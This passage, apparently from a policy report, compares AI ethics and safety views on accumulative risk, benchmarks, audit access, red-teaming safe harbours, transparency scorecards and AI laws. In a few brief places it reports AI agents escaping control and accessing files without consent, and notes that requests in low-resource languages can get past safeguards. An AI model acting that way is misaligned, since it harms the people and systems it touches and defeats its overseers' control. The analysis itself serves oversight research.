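The 2022 claim that worries about losing control of AI are "extremely premature" is therefore out of date, at least for limited losses of control. So is the broader suggestion that such worries assume the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated goal, because the agents caused trouble precisely where the industry lacked that ability.

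The rest of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* still holds. A stronger model still can't tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, because the face doesn't contain that information. It also can't predict crime accurately from police records that mostly reflect where officers chose to look. A benefits program can still ruin people if nobody checks its data. These failures are poor evidence about what the best models can do, just as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is poor evidence that a particular hiring tool works.

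### How present harms could add up to an existential one

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a theory that joins the two kinds of concern. Most writing on existential risk describes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly escapes control. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from many AI systems weaken a society's ability to recover, until some shock causes a collapse that it can't reverse.

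Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and targeted propaganda have made people distrust what they see, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has destroyed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and governments can't coordinate a response because each is struggling with unrest and failing infrastructure at home. Faulty AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make things worse, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

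A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a healthy society has a 1% chance of never recovering from a severe attack, and a badly weakened one has a 10% chance. Over five attacks, the chance of permanent collapse is about 5% for the healthy society and 41% for the weakened one. The attacks are equally severe in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the earlier harms that weakened the second society.

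One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread around the world, but most societies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the monitoring and simulations still need a lot of development. For now, the theory describes a possible path without estimating its probability.

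It does have a large advantage in this dispute because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Someone could accept it while sharing Bender's view that superintelligence will never arrive. Raji and colleagues could accept it too, since badly made systems help to cause the collapse it describes. It also supports two kinds of oversight. Kasirzadeh recommends both central control of the most advanced development, as with nuclear weapons, and regulators in each sector who share data about growing problems, as financial regulators do.

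Ethics researchers may still dislike this reasoning, because it could seem to imply that discrimination, such as a wrongful arrest, matters very little unless it could help to bring down civilisation. Kasirzadeh doesn't say this, and notes that not all social harms have existential implications. The theory adds a reason to prevent present harms, and the existing reasons still apply.

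## Research on testing AI systems

Arguments about what AI can do often turn into arguments about tests. *AI 2027* puts more trust in test scores than Kapoor and Narayanan do, but doubts about testing are common in both AI ethics and AI safety, and researchers from the two communities have proposed many of the same fixes. They disagree more about what to test for and who should do the testing.

### Tests that miss their target

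A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what its makers say it measures. For example, school mathematics problems may be a poor measure of reasoning if they were in a model's training data and the model can answer from memory.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine specialists recorded how each benchmark's creators defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and supported their conclusions. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, about what counts as harm, so the definition of "harmlessness" is contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks,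 and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Test questions chosen for convenience can also mislead researchers. An exam that bans calculators, for example, will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model could do well on questions borrowed from it and still fail on larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate. When two specialists coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only published benchmarks, so it can't show how good AI companies' private tests are.

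Both communities make this complaint. One of the review's authors works at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the review's definition of a benchmark builds on work led by Deborah Raji, who also led *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper that found many benchmarks "do not have a clear definition of what they claim to measure". They also quote a safety paper about probes, which are tools for reading a model's internal activity. Researchers had hoped certain probes could tell whether a model takes a sentence to be true, but the probes may only detect whether the sentence contains a word like "not".

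*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and with the computing power used in training. For example, a company might train a larger model whose score on a truthfulness test rises from 60 to 75 simply because it knows more facts. The company could advertise this as progress on safety although nobody there had done any safety work. The paper calls this "safetywashing" and recommends that the field pursue goals that can improve separately from capability.

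A test can be useful even if its scores correlate with general capability. Someone who relies on a model for facts is better off if it makes fewer mistakes, whatever the cause. Scores on dangerous-capability evaluations can also be expected to rise with general capability, because a better programmer is usually a better hacker, but on those tests a higher score means a more dangerous model. The correlation mainly limits what companies can take credit for.

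### How much an auditor needs to see

Even a well-designed test can miss a lot if the tester sees only a chat window. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can study the model's weights and internal activity and can fine-tune it (train it a little further). Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation, source code and results of the company's own tests.

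They give several reasons for wanting more than black-box access. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor who guesses at them will probably miss rare failures. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and use this to search for failures directly. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

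These reasons apply to bias as well as to weapons. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and an auditor who can inspect the training data may find out why.

Casper and colleagues presented the paper at FAccT, the main ethics conference, although most of its well-known authors work on safety. They include Max Tegmark, David Krueger and three researchers from Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Ethics researchers contributed mainly through earlier work that the paper draws on, including a list by Raji and others of common problems with audits, such as narrow scope and secret results.

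Companies worry that auditors could leak a model. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that stops them from copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room with legal penalties for leaks. Google also told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

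*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. Auditors can query an AI system repeatedly, whatever its internal design, and the results are evidence about the system people actually use. But the paper defends black-box access as a minimum, so the two positions are compatible. A regulator could require it for every audited system and deeper access for the riskiest ones.

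Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025, companies still gave most outside evaluators no more access than ordinary users. A few evaluators, including government institutes, had seen more, such as a model's written reasoning or internal company documents.

### Protection for people who find flaws

Deeper access helps only the auditors a company lets in. Anyone else who wants to test a commercial model must open an account, and the terms of service often forbid the most useful tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or any chance to appeal. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Some researchers therefore chose milder subjects. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because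 they didn't know whether they could publish or had to warn the company first.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep because the company must decide whether an account belongs to a researcher or a criminal while the suspicious activity is happening. They propose letting trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or giving people a proper appeal after a suspension.

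The paper's 23 authors are hard to sort into an ethics group and a safety group. Zheng-Xin Yong, Alexander Robey and Patrick Chao study how to get past a model's safeguards, a subject that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety. Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which backed the accompanying open letter. Longpre and colleagues report that hundreds of people signed the letter. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, had already proposed legal protection for outside auditors. The demand for protection applies equally to people testing for racist answers and people testing for instructions to make a weapon.

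Companies have adopted part of the proposal. None of the seven leading developers in the original study offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research". In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which connects companies with people who look for security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to relax some of their terms of service and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work.

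The scheme is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and decides what to commission from them. Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before they disclose a flaw, and says this is to coordinate timing. Advance notice is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit at once, but it is harder to justify for evidence of bias, since people may already be suffering from the bias and publication gives an attacker little help.

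### One set of results, two questions

Suppose a bank's chatbot checks customers' identities before giving them access to their accounts. Testers pose as customers and make 1,000 attempts to get in, 900 on the accounts of customers who write in English and 100 on the accounts of customers who write in a language the model handles badly. The chatbot wrongly lets them in 18 times in the first group and 8 times in the second, so the error rates are 2% and 8%, or 2.6% overall.

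A safety tester asks whether an attacker can ever succeed. A single attempt on an English speaker's account fails 98% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once, so a 2% error rate offers little protection against software that can keep trying.

An ethics tester asks who is harmed by the errors. Although the average is 2.6%, one customer in ten faces four times the risk that the others do. This tester would also want to know whether victims get their money back and how often the chatbot locks out genuine customers. The tester can't learn how often lockouts happen from a log that covers only impostors.

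An attacker who learns about the weaker language will choose accounts that use it, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds will then be about 57%, compared with 18% for the English accounts. Real attackers could also exploit weaker languages, because Yong and others have shown that requests in less widely used languages can get past a model's safeguards. Testing for unequal errors can therefore uncover a security hole, and security testing can show which customers a company has neglected.

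Still, each tester would have planned the 1,000 attempts differently. A safety tester needs many attempts at the same target, because ten attempts on an English speaker's account would all fail about 82% of the time, making the chatbot look secure. That figure assumes the attempts are independent. If one trick always works but only 2% of testers think of it, repeating a different trick achieves nothing. Safety testers therefore want skilled attackers and a variety of methods as well as a large number of attempts.

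An ethics tester needs enough people from each group. If the observed error rate in the second language is 8% over 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. With 500 attempts in each language and the same observed rate, that range would narrow to about 6% to 11%. Buolamwini and Gebru balanced their collection of faces for the same reason.

| | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Sociotechnical evaluation |
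|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the model ever do this? | Who is harmed, and what happens to them next? |
| Who makes the attempts | Experts with the best available tools | People like the system's real users |
| Sample | Many attempts at a few hard tasks | Enough people from every affected group |
| Worrying result | One success that would give an attacker serious help | A large gap between groups, or no remedy for victims |
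| Why a good result may mislead | The testers were too few or too unskilled | The test conditions were unlike daily life |

The difference in tools matters more as models become agents. OpenAI notes in its advice on outside evaluations that testers used to treat a model like a chatbot that answers one question, whereas current models use software and work through many steps. A tester who withholds those tools may underestimate what an attacker could do. Sociotechnical evaluation has a different problem, because giving the model better tools reveals nothing about the people who use it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper's objection that ordinary tests of a model "cannot measure its impact on human perception and behavior".

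The disagreement becomes substantive when testers must share one budget or one pass mark. The bank's chatbot would pass under a rule that requires an average error rate below 3%, and both testers would object. Separate pass marks would satisfy them both. It would be harder to agree on a stricter identity check that stops nearly all impostors but locks out many genuine customers who write in the second language. A safety tester might accept that trade-off and an ethics tester might reject it, and more testing alone could not settle the disagreement.

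### Company teams and government institutes

People in both communities use the same homework metaphor to criticise leaving tests to companies. Brundage and colleagues, most of whom work on AI safety or governance, object to companies "grading their own homework". In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, joined a dozen other groups in saying that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Rumman Chowdhury, who led the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, made the same complaint in a keynote, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

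Company teams know a system best and can test it long before release, but they face pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a release date. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". That wording leaves open who decides when they are appropriate, the question critics of company testing care about most.

Government institutes don't depend on sales of the models they test. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But ministers can change what a government institute studies, as British ministers did in 2025.

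When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would work mainly on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and gain a new team on criminal misuse.

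The government denied that this was much of a change. Ian Hogarth, chair of the institute (AISI), said that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). His claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, though the institute's choice of tests partly supports it. AISI's description of its evaluations includes societal impacts among the priorities, but the examples are manipulation and unsafe advice.

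The new remit dropped the central subject of AI ethics but kept the safety community's concern with loss of control. Kyle wrote in his letter that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that national security is "an essential duty of any government", as UKAuthority reported. He objected that the government had promised to study a wider range of harms and now had no clear plan for them. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that Kyle's department deals with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on assurance.

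The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports developing remedies for bias, while the institute tests frontier models in partnership with their developers. In its reply, the government names no body that would test those models for bias.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle presented those partnerships as a strength because they make scientific tests possible. Both have a point while access is voluntary, because a company can shut out an institute that embarrasses it. A legal duty to grant access would ease the conflict, and some European rules on evaluation move in that direction.

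Others cared less about the name. MacKenzie reports in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that security and safety "go hand in hand" and that the work had to continue. This is a good answer to anyone who feared that the institute would stop studying dangerous models, but it doesn't address Birtwistle's complaint about a subject the institute had given up.

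The international network of safety institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. In guidance from July 2026, the network described outside evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI (NAAIMES, 2026).

### Auditors for hire

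In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of frontier developers, Fortune (2026) reported. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published at the same time, sets out the institute's plan. Auditors would check a company's claims and examine its security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. The paper's many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Casper and Charlotte Stix, who had earlier proposed agreements between the two communities. Not all the co-authors endorse every claim in the paper.

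The plan has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the fourth they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best current practice and count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, but the top two are not yet feasible.

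Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The plan does not treat bias as a separate category, and it sets aside structural risks such as economic upheaval. Brundage and colleagues checked their list against 300 recent incidents and found that it covered all except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very serious harm. The first exception is a large one for AI ethics. For example, the plan would not cover a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, because a face-recognition program is not a frontier model.

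The plan also omits companies that only use someone else's model, such as the bank in the example. Brundage and colleagues say other assessments should cover particular uses, and that they don't object to audits of structural risks. Their disagreement with ethics researchers is therefore mostly about which audits should come first.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. But auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, which committed accounting fraud while paid auditors were checking their books. They want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between the AI and auditing industries, and a public-interest body to supervise the auditors.

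By September 2026, outside assessment had become a popular idea. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes proposals from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. When the heads of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders replied with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, publish their methods and findings, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on the result. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations with different viewpoints.

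OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned organisation is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Gebru's charge that AI executives favour self-regulation fits this plan better than it fits their earlier position.

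AI companies have since agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair. With so few customers in the market, an auditor can't easily risk losing one, and even an auditor paid a fixed fee will hope to be hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and provide funding, which would make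 auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit finding an expiry condition, so that a major update to a model would cancel the old result and prompt a new review.

### A role for the people affected

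Under AVERI's plan, auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and the best practice of its industry. The bank's chatbot could pass such an audit with unequal error rates if none of these standards mentioned them. Many ethics researchers therefore want the people a system affects to help decide what testers measure, but safety papers rarely discuss this idea.

Customers who write in the second language might report, for instance, that a weekend without access to their wages hurts them more than a small theft that the bank refunds. Engineers who counted only break-ins would not learn this. Longpre and colleagues add that companies' own testing programmes tend to favour researchers with connections, so the people who notice a problem first may have no way to report it.

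The public can play only a limited part in testing AI models for weapons risks. Most people can't judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and publishing the instructions so that they could try could help someone make a weapon. Specialists therefore have to run these tests in private. The public can still help decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is a question of values. People affected by a chatbot at a bank or benefits office can do much more, including testing it themselves if the company has promised not to sue them or close their accounts.

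## What each side wants companies to disclose

Most people will never test an AI system themselves, so what they know about it depends largely on what its developer publishes. Both communities want developers to publish more, but they began with different readers in mind.

### From datasheets to safety frameworks

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a document that records where a collection of data came from, who gathered it and what it is unsuitable for. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Deborah Raji, proposed the model card. It describes one model and reports its error rates separately for different groups of people, as *Gender Shades* did. Before buying a diagnostic program, a hospital could use the model card to check whether the program is less accurate for older women.

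Frontier developers now publish system cards, which are much longer and concentrate on safety tests and safeguards. Most also publish safety frameworks, which are promises about future models. In a framework, a company says which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them.

| Document | What it covers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The origin, contents and gaps of a data collection | Developers deciding whether to use the data |
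| Model card | A model's intended uses and its errors for each group | Buyers, regulators and people the model affects |
| System card | Test results and safeguards for a released system | Safety researchers, regulators and customers |
| Safety framework | Danger thresholds and planned responses | Regulators and anyone checking whether the company keeps its word |

Many model cards no longer serve their original purpose. Many companies publish a model card or technical report, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies no points for what they disclosed about a model's size, design and origins.

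Safety frameworks have a different weakness because companies can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Few frameworks define their thresholds numerically, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has crossed one.

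### How the two scorecards work

The transparency index has 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. They cover the resources used to build a model (34), the model and its release (30), and what happens once people use it (36). Two researchers scored each of 13 companies on every question and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

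Every question is worth one point, and twenty questions are about training data while five are about risks. A company that discloses nothing about its data therefore loses four times as many points as one that discloses nothing about its risks.

The Safety Index grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. It has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded nine companies on the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades. Existential safety has only four indicators but counts for a sixth of the total, so a company with a B (3.0) in every other area and an F (0) in that one would average 2.5.

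Both scorecards partly measure cooperation. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. Two of the institute's 37 indicators record whether a company answered that survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company could reasonably decline to endorse the statement and still have good safety practices.

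Neither scorecard represents a whole community. Wan and colleagues drew on ethics research for their questions about data and labour, but they also cite work on model theft and dangerous uses. The Safety Index panel includes David Krueger and Stuart Russell, who work on existential risk, and Sneha Revanur, whose youth organisation, Encode, has campaigned against algorithmic bias.

### What the lists have in common

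By a rough count, half of the Safety Index's 37 indicators have a counterpart in the transparency index. A much smaller share of the transparency index's questions has a counterpart in the Safety Index, because almost none of the 34 about building a model do.

| In both | Only in the transparency index | Only in the Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tests and danger thresholds | Sources of training data | Trials of how much a model helps people do harm |
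| Testing by outsiders before release | Pay and protection of data workers | Monitoring of models used inside the company |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Energy, water and carbon emissions | Strategy for controlling far more capable AI |
| Whistleblower policies | Computing power and cost | Lobbying on AI safety laws |
| Rules for how the model should behave | How many people use the model, and for what | Scores on safety and fairness tests |

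The middle column is close to what one would expect on an ethics list, but the transparency index also covers several typical safety concerns, including danger thresholds and protection against theft of a model's weights. None of its 100 questions is specifically about bias, because the 2025 edition merged bias into a general category of risks.

The Safety Index covers more present harm than its name suggests. One of its six areas is "Current Harms", which xAI failed after reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people, including children. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this area probably understates present harm because it leaves out environmental damage and the concentration of power. It plans to widen the area. Neither scorecard has a separate indicator for emergency plans.

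### What companies disclose now

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues present this as a decline in openness, but they had also made the test harder and added some of the most secretive companies. Only nine questions stayed the same, and 55 were new. Companies that stopped publishing something are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

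Companies tend to disclose what helps them sell. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Ten disclosed nothing about environmental impact. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM is not in the Safety Index, which concentrates on companies at or near the frontier. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most.

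In the Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said some of this testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for a while. Testing before public release may therefore be too late if a model is dangerous to run at all.

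### What California and New York require

Two state laws legally require part of the safety list. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

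| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish | A safety framework | A safety framework |
| All frontier developers publish | A report on each new model | A report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Risks from use inside the company | Summaries go to the state | Assessments go to the state |
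| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The laws define incidents narrowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), losing control of a model counts as a critical incident in New York if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably would not have qualified, although it involved a loss of control and access to files without consent. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the law did not apply to the OpenAI hack and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

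SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The act might not cover an engineer who finds evidence of danger while working on another product. It also doesn't protect employees for reporting that a model discriminates, though other laws protect those who report illegal discrimination.

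### Who got what they asked for

No one seems to have collected the two communities' comments and testimony on these bills, so the best way to judge what each got is to compare the final laws with the two scorecards.

Safety advocates won their main demands: published frameworks, incident reports and some oversight of models in internal use. But the requirements were weaker than they wanted. Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a disclosure bill in July 2025 by adding recommendations from the governor's expert working group, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By September, the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

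New York lowered the fines in its bill but extended it to smaller disasters before it became law. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an earlier version with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The final law cut the maximum by 90%. The earlier version covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, while the final law covers those that harm more than 50.

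Neither law requires companies to disclose their training data, data workers' pay or energy use, but this need not mean that ethics groups lost to safety groups. A separate California law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, so one legislature adopted items from both lists. Encode, which has campaigned on bias, also co-sponsored SB 53. Opposition to the bill came largely from companies, and the Safety Index panel criticises OpenAI for opposing it.

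### Do the lists conflict?

Most items on the two lists are compatible, since a company can disclose both its energy use and its plans for handling a dangerous model. A few items conflict because publishing them could help someone do harm.

Wan and colleagues, for example, give a company a point for publishing the code and questions behind a risk test, so that others can repeat it. This is a good rule for a test of bias. But questions about making a virus more dangerous could help an attacker, and future models could learn the answers from the published test. A company could instead share such tests privately with a regulator or approved researchers, though it would lose the point.

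The two indexes conflict more sharply over publishing weights. The transparency index gives companies a point for it, while the Safety Index rewards them for preventing others from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights.

Companies can also exaggerate the danger of publication. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclose how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think disclosure in this much detail reduces security little, if at all.

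Secrecy about incident reports can go further than it needs to. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and that the public will get an annual summary without company names, starting in 2028. A hospital that uses the model involved may need to know that something went wrong. A state could publish the company's name, the date and the kind of harm while still keeping an attacker's method secret, which is sensible.

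Companies withhold much of what is on the ethics list for commercial reasons rather than security. An attacker gains nothing from learning what a company pays its data workers. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies keep quiet about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. IBM earned all 34 points in this part of the index, so full disclosure is possible, although IBM may have less to lose because it put the cost of its model at about $10 million, far below the cost of a frontier model. Some safety researchers might object to publishing training methods that would help rivals catch up and intensify a race, but that objection doesn't apply to wages or carbon emissions.

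### Disclosure without enforcement

Ethics researchers have long complained that disclosure can become a substitute for accountability. A company could disclose that its data workers earn $2 an hour and keep paying them the same wage. The safety side now has the same problem with safety frameworks. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can revise it, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising little.

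The fines are also small. A maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The $30 million fine in New York's earlier bill would have been 6% of revenue for a company at that threshold. Enforcement is only beginning. In September 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first full-time hire at the state's new oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general added an AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

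The Safety Index panel argues that companies can no longer be trusted to govern themselves and that outsiders must verify their claims. Ethics researchers have made the same argument about audits for years, so both communities share the complaint about weak enforcement.

Lawmakers have started to respond. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2027 will require independent audits. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

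## Submissions on the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act is a better record of the two communities' demands than the American state laws, because organisations from both commented on it for several years and sometimes drafted clauses. The European Commission's draft, proposed in April 2021, applied its main requirements to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose AI, such as the model behind a chatbot, has no single intended use, so the draft in effect exempted the companies that build it. A small recruitment firm that adapted such a model to rank applicants would have had to meet the requirements itself, although only the developer knew what was in the training data.

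### An agreement at the height of the quarrel

The Future of Life Institute asked lawmakers to close this gap in May 2022, ten months before its pause letter. Its staff drafted new articles in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) and supported them with examples of present harms, including a language model's anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide, but did not mention extinction. They argued that a single flaw in a widely used model would reappear in many products.

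In September 2022, ten European software associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the AI Act, according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). A month later, two safety organisations, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, joined eight civil liberties and digital rights groups in calling for developers of general-purpose AI to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems (*Call for better protections of people affected at the source*, 2022).

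The AI Now Institute, Gebru's DAIR and their allies made a similar case in April 2023, within three weeks of DAIR's attack on the pause letter. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers must answer for their data and design choices. Its signatories included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the following month. David Krueger, Olle Häggström and six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a safety-minded research group, also signed, as did Narayanan and Kapoor.

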